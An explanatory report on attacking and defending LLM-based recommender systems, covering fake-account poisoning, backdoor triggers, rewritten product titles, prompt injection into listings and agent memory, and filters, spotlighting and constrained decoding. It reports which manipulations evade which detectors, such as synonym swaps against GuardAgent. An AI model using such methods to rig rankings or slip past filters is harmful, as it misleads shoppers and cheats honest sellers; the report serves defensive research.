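# Layered safeguards for generative recommender systems

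## What a generative recommender is and how outsiders can influence it

A recommender system selects a few items for a person from a catalogue too large to browse. Shops use such systems for products, video services for clips and films, and news sites for articles. The systems usually rely on user feedback, which *Recommendation with Generative Models* (Deldjoo, He and colleagues, 2024) divides into explicit feedback (ratings) and implicit feedback (views and clicks). A generative recommender is a newer design in which a large language model, or a similar generative model, chooses the items, ranks them or writes the accompanying text. This change matters for security because such a model often uses item titles, descriptions and reviews, which outsiders can often write.

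### From scores to generated answers

Older recommender systems score how well each item suits each user. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) writes this score as f(u, i) for user u and item i. The system learns a vector (a list of numbers) for every user and every item from records of who bought or rated what. A common way to get the score is to multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. If a user's vector is (2, 1), a kettle at (3, 0) scores 6 and a teapot at (1, 2) scores 4. The system sorts the candidates by score and shows the top k, where k is the length of the list. The methods for learning the vectors changed from heuristics in the 1990s to matrix factorisation in the 2000s and neural networks by the mid-2010s, but the catalogue stayed fixed, so even a bad recommendation was a real item.

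Generative recommenders take three main forms. In the first, a conventional search step retrieves candidates, and a language model ranks them and explains the ranking. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Its obvious weakness is that if the search step retrieves bad candidates, the language model has only those to rank. *Toward Holistic Evaluation of Recommender Systems Powered by Generative Models* (Deldjoo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as cascading error.

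The second form does not use a candidate list. Each item gets a short code of tokens, called a "semantic ID", computed from its features, and the user's history becomes a string of these codes. *AlignPoison* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model generates the next code one token at a time while a search procedure keeps several probable codes, and how the finished codes map back to items. The prompt need not contain any product titles. OneRec, a system of this type, runs on major short-video platforms.

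The third form is an agent. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a language model that keeps a memory of the user, calls outside tools or retrieval modules, and revises its choice over several steps. Any form that writes free text can name products that do not exist.

Some definitions are broader. Hou and colleagues, for example, count a system as generative even if the generative model only produces training data for a conventional scorer. That broader class has its own problems, but only the three forms above put a generative model between the seller's words and the customer.

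### One request through a shop of a million items

A fictional online shop has one million items, two million customers and an assistant of the first form. The owners have added a memory and a web-search tool to the assistant. A customer writes that she wants a quiet kettle under £40 for a small flat.

The language model cannot process the whole catalogue for each request, because a million titles at 20 tokens each come to 20 million tokens. So the shop's software first turns her message into a vector, compares it with vectors computed in advance from every item's title and description, and keeps the nearest 100 items. The language model cannot recommend any of the other 999,900, even those it might have ranked highly.

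Next the software assembles the prompt from the shop's own instructions, her message, the titles of things she bought before, notes from earlier visits, and the 100 candidates with their descriptions and some review excerpts. If the search tool has run, the prompt also includes a passage from a website that tests kettles. The model receives all of this as one long text. It ranks the candidates, and the shop shows the first five, each with a sentence or two from the model on why it fits. Finally the software stores a note (small flat, dislikes noise, budget of £40) in the assistant's persistent memory, which it will read again in later sessions. The shop also logs her clicks and her purchase, and trains its next model on that log.

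Quite a few people other than the shop's staff can write on this path:

| Who | What they can write | Where it enters | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Messages, clicks, purchases, ratings, including those of fake accounts | Prompt, memory, interaction log | Messages at once, the log after retraining |
| Sellers | Titles and descriptions | Retrieval index, prompt, training data | At the next request, and again after retraining |
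| Reviewers | Review text and stars | Prompt, interaction log | Text at the next request, stars after retraining |
| Websites | Pages that the search tool fetches | Prompt | At once |
| Model suppliers | The model's weights, and the data behind them | The ranking model | From the day the shop installs the model |
| Tool suppliers | A tool's code, its description and its results | Prompt, and the agent's actions | At each call and each update |

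The sellers' row deserves attention because sellers don't have to break in. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardAgent*, note that merchants normally maintain their own titles and descriptions through an interface that the platform provides. A seller's text can lift the kettle into the 100 candidates or raise its position among them. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) defines the attacker's gain at either stage, for rewrites that change about a tenth of a description's tokens. The kettle's title also enters the prompt of everyone who bought it, because the prompt lists the titles of past purchases.

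Outsiders cannot directly access other parts of the system. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, argue that a realistic attacker cannot read or edit the shop's prompt, or see the model's parameters or token probabilities. Such an attacker can see part of the public interaction record, open a small number of fake accounts, and query the system a limited number of times. They criticise earlier studies for assuming more access than this. But their own attack reconstructs a working approximation of the hidden prompt from observed behaviour, uses it to train a stand-in model, and then combines altered item text with fake histories. Keeping the prompt secret therefore makes an attack harder but does not prevent it.

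### Manipulation at the time of use and in training

Which safeguards can help depends on whether manipulation happens at the time of use or in training, a distinction obscured by the last column of the table. Manipulation at the time of use changes the model's input but not its weights. If the shop deletes the offending text, the effect normally ends, although a note planted in the model's memory can outlast the text that caused it. Manipulation in training changes the weights. It has no effect until the shop retrains the model, but then it remains even if the shop deletes the data that caused it.

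A promotion attack is any manipulation meant to get a chosen item recommended to more users, and it can happen at either time. Prompt injection is narrower, in that someone places text in material the model reads and the model treats that text as an instruction. Many attacks through item text are not injections. Of the seven attacks that Yang and colleagues collected to test detectors, six alter a title by changing characters, swapping words or adding praise. These six give the model no instructions, so a filter that looks for commands would miss them. The seventh, DrunkAgent, puts instruction-like text into a description to target the agent's memory.

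Data poisoning means changing a system's behaviour by corrupting the data it learns from or retrieves. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model learns in training and shows only when a particular trigger is present. Zhang and colleagues used both in their AlignPoison experiments. They took recommenders that generate item identifiers and added fake user histories, at 1% of the training data, without changing any item text. When the fake histories were random apart from the promoted item, the share of test histories for which that item reached the top ten rose by 0.1 percentage points on a set of industrial products and by 0.0 on office products. When the histories also tied the item to a popular product, the share rose by 43.3 and 33.5 points respectively, and by 9.8 points on a set of short videos.

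Those figures cover only histories that end with the popular product. That condition makes the attack a backdoor and keeps its effect out of shop-wide averages. In the fictional shop, with two million customers, reaching 1% would take about 20,000 fake histories, and someone would have to create them without the shop noticing.

### From fake accounts to rewritten titles

The oldest way to manipulate a recommender is to feed it fake user histories. In what the literature calls a shilling attack, an attacker registers accounts that behave more or less like customers, except that they all favour one item. *Advancing Recommender Systems by mitigating Shilling attacks* (2018) distinguishes attacks that "push" an item from those that "nuke" a rival's. According to *Shilling Black-box Recommender Systems by Learning to Generate Fake User Profiles* (2022), researchers had carried out such attacks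 in experiments on YouTube, Amazon and Yelp, and Sony, Amazon and eBay had reported suffering from them in practice.

Work on detection goes back to at least 2005, when an early defence cited in *A Novel Kalman Filter Based Shilling Attack Detection Algorithm* (2019) was published. The usual approach computes features of each user's profile and looks for profiles that stand out. *Detecting Abnormal Profiles in Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems* (2015) reports that this approach had low accuracy and misclassified genuine users as attackers, with the worst results when the attack was small. Attacks have improved since. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) describes fake behaviour that matches real users in meaning as well as in statistics, and concludes that looking for statistical anomalies is no longer enough.

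Recommenders that use language models can be attacked through the item text they read. In *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported what they believed to be the first such attack. They changed product titles after training and measured the share of users who saw the target items in their top 50. On RecFormer, a recommender that works from titles, the most effective word-substitution method raised that share from 0.28% to 1.55% for sports goods and from 0.46% to 2.84% for beauty products, with three or four words changed per title. In a separate comparison on the same model, the best of four kinds of shilling attack raised the share for sports goods only from 0.289% to 0.299%.

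Padding titles with words of praise lowered exposure for sports and beauty products and left it unchanged for toys, while having GPT-3.5 write a catchier title raised exposure by 4% to 27%. The large gains came from four methods that repeatedly queried the recommender and kept whatever raised the score. They needed between 33 and 209 queries per title on average, depending on the method and the product category. Zhang and colleagues concede that this much querying is hard to do against a large commercial system. The older attack, which uses fake accounts, can still work, depending on what data the recommender uses. It had little effect on RecFormer, which relies on titles, but the identifier-generating models in the AlignPoison experiments were very sensitive to fake histories.

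A shilling detector can't detect a change to an item's text, because it works on a table with one row per account, one column per item and a rating or a click in each cell. When the seller of a kettle changes three words in its title, no cell changes, so every feature the detector computes stays the same. If the attack succeeds, the kettle will get more clicks later, but they will come from genuine customers and look genuine. The shop's quality dashboard doesn't reveal the attack either. In the sports test, NDCG@10, a standard score for how near the top the right items appear, was 0.0078 both before and after the word-substitution attack.

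### How to measure a detector and an attack

Suppose the shop checks 100 manipulated listings and 100 honest ones, and a detector flags 88 of the manipulated listings and 3 of the honest ones. The detector's recall, the share of manipulated items it catches, is 88%. Its miss rate is the remaining 12%, and its false positive rate, the share of honest items it wrongly flags, is 3%. Yang and colleagues report these rates for their detector on Amazon product data. Neither recall nor the false positive rate means much alone, because a detector could reach 100% recall by flagging everything or a 0% false positive rate by flagging nothing.

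The share of listings that are manipulated also affects how often the detector's flags are correct. In a test where half the listings are manipulated, nearly every flag is correct. If 1,000 of the shop's million items are manipulated, the same detector catches 880 of them but also flags about 30,000 honest ones, so only one flag in 35 is correct.

An attack's effect is usually measured by the exposure rate, the share of users whose top-k recommendations contain the target item. If 3 of 1,000 users had the target kettle in their lists before the attack and 15 have it afterwards, the exposure rate rose from 0.3% to 1.5%. One can accurately report that as a fivefold increase or as 12 more users in a thousand. The value of k also matters, because a place in the top 50 has some value on a page that scrolls but little in an assistant that shows five kettles.

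### Five places for protection

The path of the request suggests where safeguards can go. The shop can screen titles, reviews, messages and web pages before the model reads them. It can restrict the output, for example to products in its own catalogue. During development, it can build protections into how it trains, instructs and tests the model. It can verify the models, datasets and tools it takes from third parties. It can also monitor the system in daily operation and correct it, including its memory. Single-point filtering means relying on one check, usually input screening. Layered safeguards are several protections at different points, arranged so that one can stop what another misses.

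Positions on layering safeguards differ mostly in emphasis. Few authors claim that one filter is enough, but many test only one. After their title attacks, Zhang and colleagues tried a single defence, in which a language model corrects suspicious titles, and said that it could not fully protect the system. Yang and colleagues compared their detector with six others, each working alone. Wang and colleagues call for combining better detection, protection against backdoors and filtering of agent memories, but they present this as a programme for future research, not as a tested combination. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, work through the arithmetic of four stacked layers and then discuss where that arithmetic fails.

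## Filtering what goes in: the case for a single filter

An input filter checks text before the recommender's model reads it, and removes, cleans or flags whatever fails the check. In the fictional shop, it would go between the sellers' upload form and the retrieval index, and a copy could check web pages and customer messages as they arrive. A shop that could use only one safeguard would have good reasons to choose an input filter.

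The most practical reason to put a filter in front of the model is that it needs access only to the text. A shop that rents its language model from another company usually can't retrain it or inspect its weights. *ResumeShield* (2026), which studies instructions hidden in job applications, argues that the access each defence requires is what matters to practitioners. A filter is also quick to change. If sellers start using a new trick one morning, the shop's staff can write a rule against it by the afternoon, while retraining and retesting a recommender would normally take much longer.

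One filter can also protect several recommenders. Suppose the shop uses one model to suggest items under each product and another for a weekly email, and both read the same catalogue. Hou and colleagues report that manipulated item text written for one language-model recommender may also work on others. If the shop blocks a manipulated title at upload, it reaches neither model.

A filter records what it blocked and why, so a seller can appeal and an auditor can count the mistakes. A model trained to resist manipulation produces no such record, because it outputs only a ranking. Yang and colleagues prefer detection to robust training partly for this reason, since a platform has to identify malicious data before it can remove it.

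Checking item text takes the least computation at upload. FINOS's *User/app/model firewalling/filtering*, a guidance page from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, recommends filtering retrieval data before the system converts it to vectors, which are hard to inspect. A slow, thorough check at that stage delays nobody. *SCI-Defense* (2026) places its check later, when the platform has the customer's query and all the candidate listings, and allows one language-model call per candidate. That is practical with about ten candidates, as in its experiments, but the shop's assistant has 100 candidates per request and could need up to 100 calls each time. A check at upload takes one call per edit.

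### From blocklists to language-model judges

The simplest filters are fixed rules, such as a list of banned phrases or a pattern that matches web addresses. Text normalisation is similar but rewrites the text instead of rejecting it, for example by putting everything in lower case, stripping punctuation and deleting repeated words. It can undo an attack that inserts hyphens into words, but it doesn't correct misspellings. Rules are fast, and the shop can tell a seller exactly which rule a title broke. FINOS warns that rules detect only the simplest cases.

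A perplexity filter measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The model gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it, and the perplexity of a text of n tokens is exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ), where pᵢ is the probability of token i. If all four tokens of a short title have a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10. If a typo lowers one of those probabilities to 1 in 10,000, the perplexity rises to 56. The operator computes the perplexity of a set of honest texts, picks a threshold that few of them exceed, and flags anything above it. This method needs token probabilities but no examples of attacks. Yang and colleagues had to use an open model, Qwen3-8B, to get those probabilities.

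A trained classifier learns from labelled examples of honest and manipulated text and gives each new text a score between 0 and 1. The operator chooses the score at which to flag a text, and that choice can decide whether the classifier is usable. *PromptShield* (2025) tested PromptGuard, a popular lightweight detector, at its default threshold of 0.5. The detector caught 22.8% of attacks and wrongly flagged about 3% of harmless inputs, a rate that *PromptShield* considers too high for any model provider to accept. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) therefore compares detectors by the share of attacks they catch when the threshold allows 1% false positives. This comparison is still a little generous, because it sets the threshold on the same harmless texts it uses for the evaluation, whereas a shop has to set its threshold in advance.

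A language-model judge is a second model that receives the text along with a question, such as whether the title is an attempt at manipulation. The operator can add worked examples or written rules to the question. FINOS describes this as a common technique that takes considerable computing power, because every check runs another model. The judge also reads the suspicious text, so an attacker can try to manipulate the judge. The operator separately chooses what happens after the judge flags something. In the tests of *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for injection through files and tool results, a fixed placeholder replaced any passage that the judge flagged, and the agent continued without the passage.

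### Marking item text as data

Another approach marks which parts of the prompt come from outsiders, without removing anything. This addresses a problem described in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). Conventional secure software keeps code and data apart by design, but a language model receives the operator's instructions and a stranger's document as one stretch of ordinary language. In a recommender, a sentence in one listing can therefore change how the model treats all of them. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) describes how researchers measure this. They record which candidate the model prefers, insert an instruction into a different candidate, repeat the comparison, and count the attack as successful if the preference switches to the altered candidate.

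The usual countermeasure is spotlighting. In the version that *RAISED* (2026) describes, the operator adds a sentence to the system prompt telling the model that outside text will appear between certain markers and that it must not follow instructions found there. The software puts those markers around every piece of outside text. A companion method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after each piece of outside text, which makes the prompt longer. Neither method needs fine-tuning or a second model.

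Both methods work only if the model responds to them as intended. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves this for any marking that keeps different texts distinct. For every way a model could react to unmarked text, there is a possible model that reacts exactly the same way to the marked version, so marking alone can't guarantee security. The agent is secure in the paper's formal sense if the model never follows instructions in marked text, but the proof doesn't establish that any particular model meets this condition.

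Training can make the assumption more plausible. *ResumeShield* describes structured queries, in which the designer reserves special delimiter tokens and fine-tunes the model to take instructions only from the trusted part of the prompt. *LTBD* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and trains only the numerical representations of four delimiters, to get the model to treat outside text as "data rather than authority". Both methods need more access to the model than a shop that rents it is likely to have, so they lose the practical advantage that made filtering attractive.

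Marking has a more basic limitation in a recommender, because it helps only against hidden instructions and many attacks through item text contain none. The model is supposed to take an item's title into account, and it will do so with or without markers. *PARSE* (2026) makes a similar point about professional documents, where spotlighting works against obvious injections but gives no signal when the manipulated text resembles the surrounding document.

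### GuardAgent, a filter built for item text

GuardAgent, Yang and colleagues' detector, is the best evidence for a single filter in recommendation. It is a language-model judge that revises its own written rules. A language model first writes a short list of rules about typical signs of promotion, such as exaggerated claims and false urgency. In the action step, the agent receives pairs of titles, one honest and one manipulated, and must pick the manipulated one and explain its choice. A label then shows whether it was right.

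The agent saves its mistakes and begins the reflection step after three. It compares the two titles within each pair to find what misled it, looks for patterns that recur across the three pairs, and rewrites its rules. The prompt includes instructions to refine existing rules before adding new ones, and to stop treating ordinary marketing language as a strong sign of manipulation. The agent's short-term memory contains the current rules, and its long-term memory contains labeled past examples. To judge a new title, the agent retrieves the three most similar past examples, applies the rules, and returns a yes or no with an explanation. GPT-3.5-turbo made the choices during the learning stage, and GPT-5 did the reflection and the final detection.

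Yang and colleagues tested it on musical instruments from Amazon (10,620 items) and businesses from Yelp (1,318). They used a tenth of the Amazon items and all the Yelp businesses as targets, and kept 30% of the samples for testing. The six standard attacks were adding typos, inserting punctuation, substituting synonyms, substituting words that suit the context, appending words of praise, and having a GPT model rewrite the whole title. The six rival detectors were a perplexity filter, a fine-tuned classifier (RoBERTa-base) and four simpler language-model judges.

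| Detector | Amazon recall | Amazon false positive rate | Yelp recall | Yelp false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the question only | 0.32 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Judge with random examples | 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Judge with similar examples | 0.79 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.04 |
| Judge with fixed rules | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.64 | 0.04 |
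| Perplexity filter | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GuardAgent | 0.88 | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.01 |

The perplexity filter flagged manipulated titles about as often as honest ones, so it was close to useless. This is partly because Yang and colleagues set a strict threshold so that the filter would flag fewer than 1% of honest titles. Product titles are also hard for this method to screen. An honest title is often a string of brand names, sizes and abbreviations, which a language model probably already predicts badly, so one odd word may not stand out.

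GuardAgent clearly outperforms the next-best detector on Amazon. On Yelp, its recall is only 3 points higher than that of a judge with similar examples, and its main gain is a drop in false positives from 4% to 1%. GuardAgent still missed nearly a third of the manipulated business names.

Yang and colleagues' ablation study, which removed one component at a time, complicates the claim that filters are quick to update. Without the learned rules, recall fell from 0.88 to 0.79 on Amazon and from 0.68 to 0.65 on Yelp. Without the retrieved examples, it fell to 0.81 and 0.54. It fell most, to 0.67 and 0.49, when the agent no longer learned from its mistakes in batches, which was worse than having no learned rules at all. A shop that writes a new rule after every incident can therefore end up with a weaker filter than it started with, unless it tests each change against older cases.

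GuardAgent did well against typos, punctuation and whole-title rewrites, but less well against word substitution. Yang and colleagues suggest that titles vary so much that a synonym usually looks plausible, and that business names vary even more than product titles. This weakness matters because word substitution produced some of the largest gains in exposure in the 2024 experiments on RecFormer.

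Yang and colleagues also tested GuardAgent on DrunkAgent, the attack on an agent's memory. GuardAgent had learned only from the six standard attacks, yet it caught every case with negligible false positives. That is encouraging, but DrunkAgent's text is easy to spot. In the example they analyse, GuardAgent's explanation lists repeated exclamation marks, capitalised markers and an open demand for the top ranking. A better test of generalisation would use an unfamiliar attack that reads like a normal listing.

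One candidate is Zhao and colleagues' method, which rewrites a title in the style of popular items, keeps the product's name, and accepts the result only if its meaning stays close to the original. In their example, an eyebrow pencil gets a tidier title that includes the net weight. Together with fake accounts, the rewritten titles raised the rate at which the promoted beauty products reached the top ten from 0.0105% to 0.0405%, a small effect of about three more hits per ten thousand lists. Zhao and colleagues didn't test any filter against the method, and it's hard to say what a filter should do with such a title, since honest sellers tidy up their titles too.

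Two choices in the GuardAgent test's design also limit what its rates mean for a real shop. Half the test samples were manipulated, whereas the share in a real catalogue is presumably much smaller. Yang and colleagues also kept only manipulated texts that had succeeded in raising an item's exposure. That is sensible if the aim is to stop harm, but it doesn't show how the detector handles the failed attempts that a shop would also receive. The attacks used their published default settings, so nobody had tuned them to get past GuardAgent. The agent also learns from correct labels, which a shop doesn't automatically have and somebody must supply.

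### When one listing in a thousand is manipulated

The balanced samples matter a great deal once the filter runs on a whole catalogue. If p is the share of manipulated listings, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is pr / (pr + (1 − p)f). With GuardAgent's Amazon rates and p at one half, as in the test, 97% of flags are correct.

If 1,000 of the shop's million items are manipulated, as in the earlier example, the share of flags that are correct drops to about 3% (880 correct and 29,970 wrong). With the Yelp rates, it is about 6% (680 correct and 9,990 wrong).

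Better recall would hardly help, because even if the filter caught all 1,000 manipulated items, only 3.2% of its flags would be correct at the same false positive rate. For half the flags to be correct at a recall of 0.88, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, a thirty-fourth of the measured rate. The published figures are also too coarse to settle the matter. A false positive rate reported as 0.01 could be between 0.005 and 0.015, which in this shop means 5,000 to 15,000 honest items flagged.

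Other detectors have the same problem. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) calculated that when the mix changes from 9 harmless texts per injection to 999, the share of flags that are correct falls from 89% to 7% for one trained classifier and from 81% to 4% for another. The first classifier also wrongly flagged at least 15.5% of harmless texts chosen to be difficult, unless it was allowed to miss more than half the attacks.

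The assumed rate of one manipulated listing in a thousand may be too low. *PIDS-Bench* presents that rate as realistic for prompt injection in general, but sellers have a financial motive to improve their ranking, and mild manipulation of titles may be far more common. If one listing in a hundred were manipulated, 23% of the flags would be correct.

The best argument for the filter is that a flag doesn't have to mean removal. It can instead send the listing to human review, which Yang and colleagues recommend for decisions with serious consequences. For that purpose, 3% is quite useful, because a reviewer who works through the flags finds one manipulated item in 35, compared with one in a thousand when picking listings at random. At a minute per listing, the full queue would take about 514 hours, or 13 weeks for one full-time reviewer, but the shop only has to do that once. If sellers add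 or edit 10,000 listings a day with the same mix, the filter produces about 310 flags a day, which take roughly five hours to review.

This reply seems right for item text, with some reservations. Reviewers who see 34 honest listings for every manipulated one may start approving listings out of habit, and a swapped synonym can be as hard for a person to detect as for the filter. The shop also has to decide whether a flagged listing stays visible during review, since an honest brand loses sales if its listing disappears from the results. Review doesn't catch the 120 manipulated items that the filter missed, and a second safeguard would help only if it caught some of them. There is no time to review web pages fetched during a request, but the software can drop a flagged passage and use another page, so a false alarm does much less harm.

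### Three filters against altered reviews and photographs

In the GuardAgent test, the filter was given the manipulated text and only had to recognise it. *VENOMREC* (Guan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested filters that could observe only part of an attack. The target was VIP5, a recommender that combines each item's text with its picture. In this data-poisoning attack, a few compromised accounts contribute reviews and images with small coordinated changes, and the recommender learns from them the next time it trains. Guan and colleagues used 0.1% of the users, about 39 accounts in their clothing dataset, to promote an item from the least popular fifth of the catalogue.

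Without the attack, the item appeared in nobody's top 20. With it, the exposure rate was 0.717 in the few-shot setting and 0.732 in the zero-shot setting, where the prompt contains no example interactions. Guan and colleagues then tested three filters separately. One examined user histories, LexNorm normalised the text using rules like those described above, and Freq-Rarity deleted words that were rare or absent in a clean collection of reviews and product data.

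| Filter | Top 20, few-shot | Top 20, zero-shot | Top 5, few-shot | Top 5, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.717 | 0.732 | 0.116 | 0.134 |
| User-history filter | 0.717 | 0.728 | 0.114 | 0.130 |
| LexNorm | 0.710 | 0.674 | 0.148 | 0.136 |
| Freq-Rarity | 0.682 | 0.636 | 0.100 | 0.075 |

No filter brought the top-20 exposure rate below 0.636, and Guan and colleagues conclude from these rates that text cleaning alone does not eliminate the promotion. The top-five figures, which matter more for an assistant that shows five kettles, are more mixed. Freq-Rarity cut exposure by 44% in the zero-shot setting, a worthwhile gain, but by only 14% in the few-shot setting. LexNorm raised few-shot exposure from 0.116 to 0.148.

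The user-history filter failed because, like the older shilling detectors, it measures nothing that changes when an attacker rewrites a review or alters a picture. It is an autoencoder, a model trained to compress data and then reconstruct it, and its data are a few statistics about each user's history: the length, the share of distinct items, and several figures on how popular those items are. If the model reconstructs a user's statistics badly, the filter treats that user as abnormal and removes the account.

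The filter could have caught the attack only through the compromised accounts' histories, which also contained the promoted item. Removing those accounts would also have removed the altered reviews and images. Exposure hardly changed, so the filter presumably kept most of the accounts, which suggests that about 39 histories with one extra unpopular item looked normal.

The text filters processed the altered words, but the attack picks replacements that keep the text fluent, so lower-casing it or deleting its rare words leaves most of it intact. The filters were also fairly simple and adapted from older work. Guan and colleagues did not try a language-model judge, which might have done better. Even a perfect text filter would not have changed the altered images. In the few-shot setting, the item still reached 42% of users' top 20 when Guan and colleagues altered the histories and images but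 kept the original text.

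## Restricting what comes out

An input filter has to detect manipulation, which is difficult when the manipulation is a swapped synonym or a slightly altered photograph. An output safeguard only has to check the recommender's answer against a rule, such as requiring every recommended item to be in the catalogue, and reject any answer that breaks it. Because it checks the answer itself, the same safeguard applies whether the fault comes from a manipulated title, a planted note in the memory, a backdoor or an ordinary mistake by the model.

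Software can enforce some of these rules exactly, which avoids the problem that a detector's false alarms can outnumber its correct ones when manipulation is rare. For example, refusing a product that the shop doesn't sell is always correct. An attacker also gains little by studying such a rule, because no choice of words can add a product to the catalogue.

### Constrained decoding with four items

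Constrained decoding limits the model to permitted outputs at each generation step. It suits recommenders that generate an item's code token by token. Suppose the fictional shop uses such a recommender and has only four items in its catalogue: a quiet kettle with the code 7-2-5, a travel kettle (7-2-9), a teapot (7-4-1) and a toaster (3-8-6). The shop's software arranges the codes in a prefix tree, in which codes that begin with the same tokens share a branch.

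| Tokens so far | Allowed next tokens | Items still possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 7 | All four |
| 7 | 2, 4 | Both kettles, the teapot |
| 7-2 | 5, 9 | Both kettles |
| 7-2-5 | None, the code is complete | The quiet kettle |

At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. The software looks up the allowed tokens in the tree, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. If the model starts with 0.5 for token 7, 0.2 for token 3 and 0.3 for token 4, the software removes token 4 because no code begins with it. The probabilities of tokens 7 and 3 become 0.71 and 0.29. When the model picks 7, the software follows that branch and repeats the procedure until the code is complete. If the search keeps several partial codes at once, the software does this for each.

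Without the tree, the model could generate 7-4-5, which is not the code of any item, even though all its tokens are common and 7-4 begins a real code. With the tree, the only token allowed after 7-4 is 1. As long as the tree matches the catalogue, it prevents the model from generating nonexistent codes, whatever input the model receives and however an attacker has corrupted its training.

Rescaling can hide the model's uncertainty. Suppose that after token 7 the model gives a probability of 0.90 to token 6, which leads to no item, 0.06 to token 2 and 0.04 to token 4. The software removes token 6 and rescales the other two to 0.6 and 0.4. The customer then sees a kettle or a teapot, although the model put 90% of its probability on something the shop doesn't sell. The shop can log how much probability the software removes and show nothing when the amount is too large.

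The method requires control over token probabilities, which a shop may not have if it rents its model. A simpler version works for an assistant that chooses among 100 candidates. The shop numbers the candidates, and the model returns five numbers. Ordinary code then rejects any number outside the list and takes the titles, prices and links from the catalogue. This gives the same guarantee, but a rejected answer requires another call to the model.

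Hou and colleagues list dependence on fixed candidate sets as one weakness of conventional recommenders. Constrained decoding deliberately reintroduces a fixed set, and the language model selects items from it.

### How often models name things that don't exist

Deldjoo and colleagues list invented items among the new risks of generative recommenders, giving the example of a "PalmSky Beach Resort" that appears nowhere in the database. They draw on the literature rather than their own experiment, so the example illustrates this kind of failure but doesn't show how often it happens.

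Web addresses resemble item codes in that a plausible string is useless unless it identifies the right thing. In 2025 the security company Netcraft asked a model in everyday language for the websites of 50 brands. According to Techlicious, the model gave a wrong address about a third of the time. That figure comes from older models and a different task, so it is a poor estimate of the error rate for a shop's catalogue today.

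Constrained decoding makes it impossible for the model to recommend nonexistent items, so a shop only needs to measure how often the model does so without it. The shop can do this by letting the model answer freely in a test and counting the answers that match no catalogue entry. If there are few, constrained decoding is a simple safeguard against occasional errors. A high rate would suggest that the model is often guessing, and forcing each guess onto a real item wouldn't make the recommendations good.

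A prefix tree guarantees that a recommended item exists, but not that it is a good recommendation. The items promoted in the AlignPoison experiments had valid codes, so a prefix tree would have allowed every token in them. The guarantee also doesn't cover free text, so the assistant can pick a real kettle and then mention an imaginary one in the explanation.

### Stock, age and legal limits

The shop can enforce further rules by removing items from the tree before the model starts. If the travel kettle sells out, the software deletes 7-2-9, and the only token allowed after 7-2 is 5. If the teapot sells out, the software has to delete the whole 7-4 branch, or the model could get stuck halfway through a code. Age and legal limits work the same way, but the tree then depends on who the customer is and where she lives.

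Such rules are only as reliable as the data behind them. A shop's stock count comes from its own warehouse, but on a marketplace the seller may fill in the age rating, and a false entry gets an item past a correctly applied rule. Some policies can't be checked against any data field. Deldjoo and colleagues give the example of a system that recommends alcohol to a user from a culture that discourages it. Software can enforce a legal age limit with a lookup, but preventing this recommendation requires a guess about the customer, which could be wrong or offensive.

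### Comparing the explanation with the item record

A valid item can come with a false explanation. The assistant might recommend a real kettle and add that it costs £35, holds 1.7 litres and is the quietest in its class. A grounding check splits this explanation into claims and compares each with the item record. Software can compare the price and capacity exactly or, better, insert them from the record so that the model never writes them. Checking the noise claim requires noise figures for other kettles, and if the shop has none, the software can delete the claim.

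The same check can compare the answer with the customer's conditions, such as her £40 budget. Deldjoo and colleagues describe failures to meet such conditions as another new risk, and give the example of a user who hates horror films but is later recommended one.

Errors of fact seem to be common in general-purpose assistants. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports a test by Product.ai, a startup that checks product claims and so has an interest in finding mistakes. Product.ai asked free and paid versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity 220 questions about products such as laptops, mattresses and sunscreen, repeating each question five times per service. It found a repeatable factual conflict in 86% of the questions. One service that differs from the others may be enough to create a conflict, so this figure isn't an error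 rate for single answers. But if answers give different weights for the same laptop, at least one is wrong, and a shop usually has a record of the correct weight.

The check fails when the manipulation is in the record. If a seller writes "whisper-quiet" in the description, an explanation that repeats the phrase will match the record. The shop can check claims against only the fields it has verified, or attribute unverified claims to the seller, as in "the seller describes it as quiet".

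Personal data needs a separate check, because the prompt contains the customer's purchases and notes from earlier visits. Deldjoo and colleagues warn that adversarial prompts can make a model leak this context, and point to guardrails that detect and redact it. Exact matching finds a stored email or delivery address, but not a sentence that reveals an illness indirectly. Detecting indirect disclosures or unsafe content requires assessing meaning, which takes a trained classifier or a language-model judge. These output checks therefore miss some cases and raise false alarms, as input filters do.

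### Why open-web recommenders need merchant checks

An assistant that recommends shops from the open web can't rely on a closed catalogue as a shop's own assistant can, because nobody has a complete list of honest merchants from which to build a tree. In September 2026 Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeiters, tested such assistants. As Clubic's *Chatbots IA* reports, Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity five kinds of shopping question about 151 brands and analysed 6,795 answers. It checked the 4,437 websites in them for signs such as redirects, security certificates and implausible prices.

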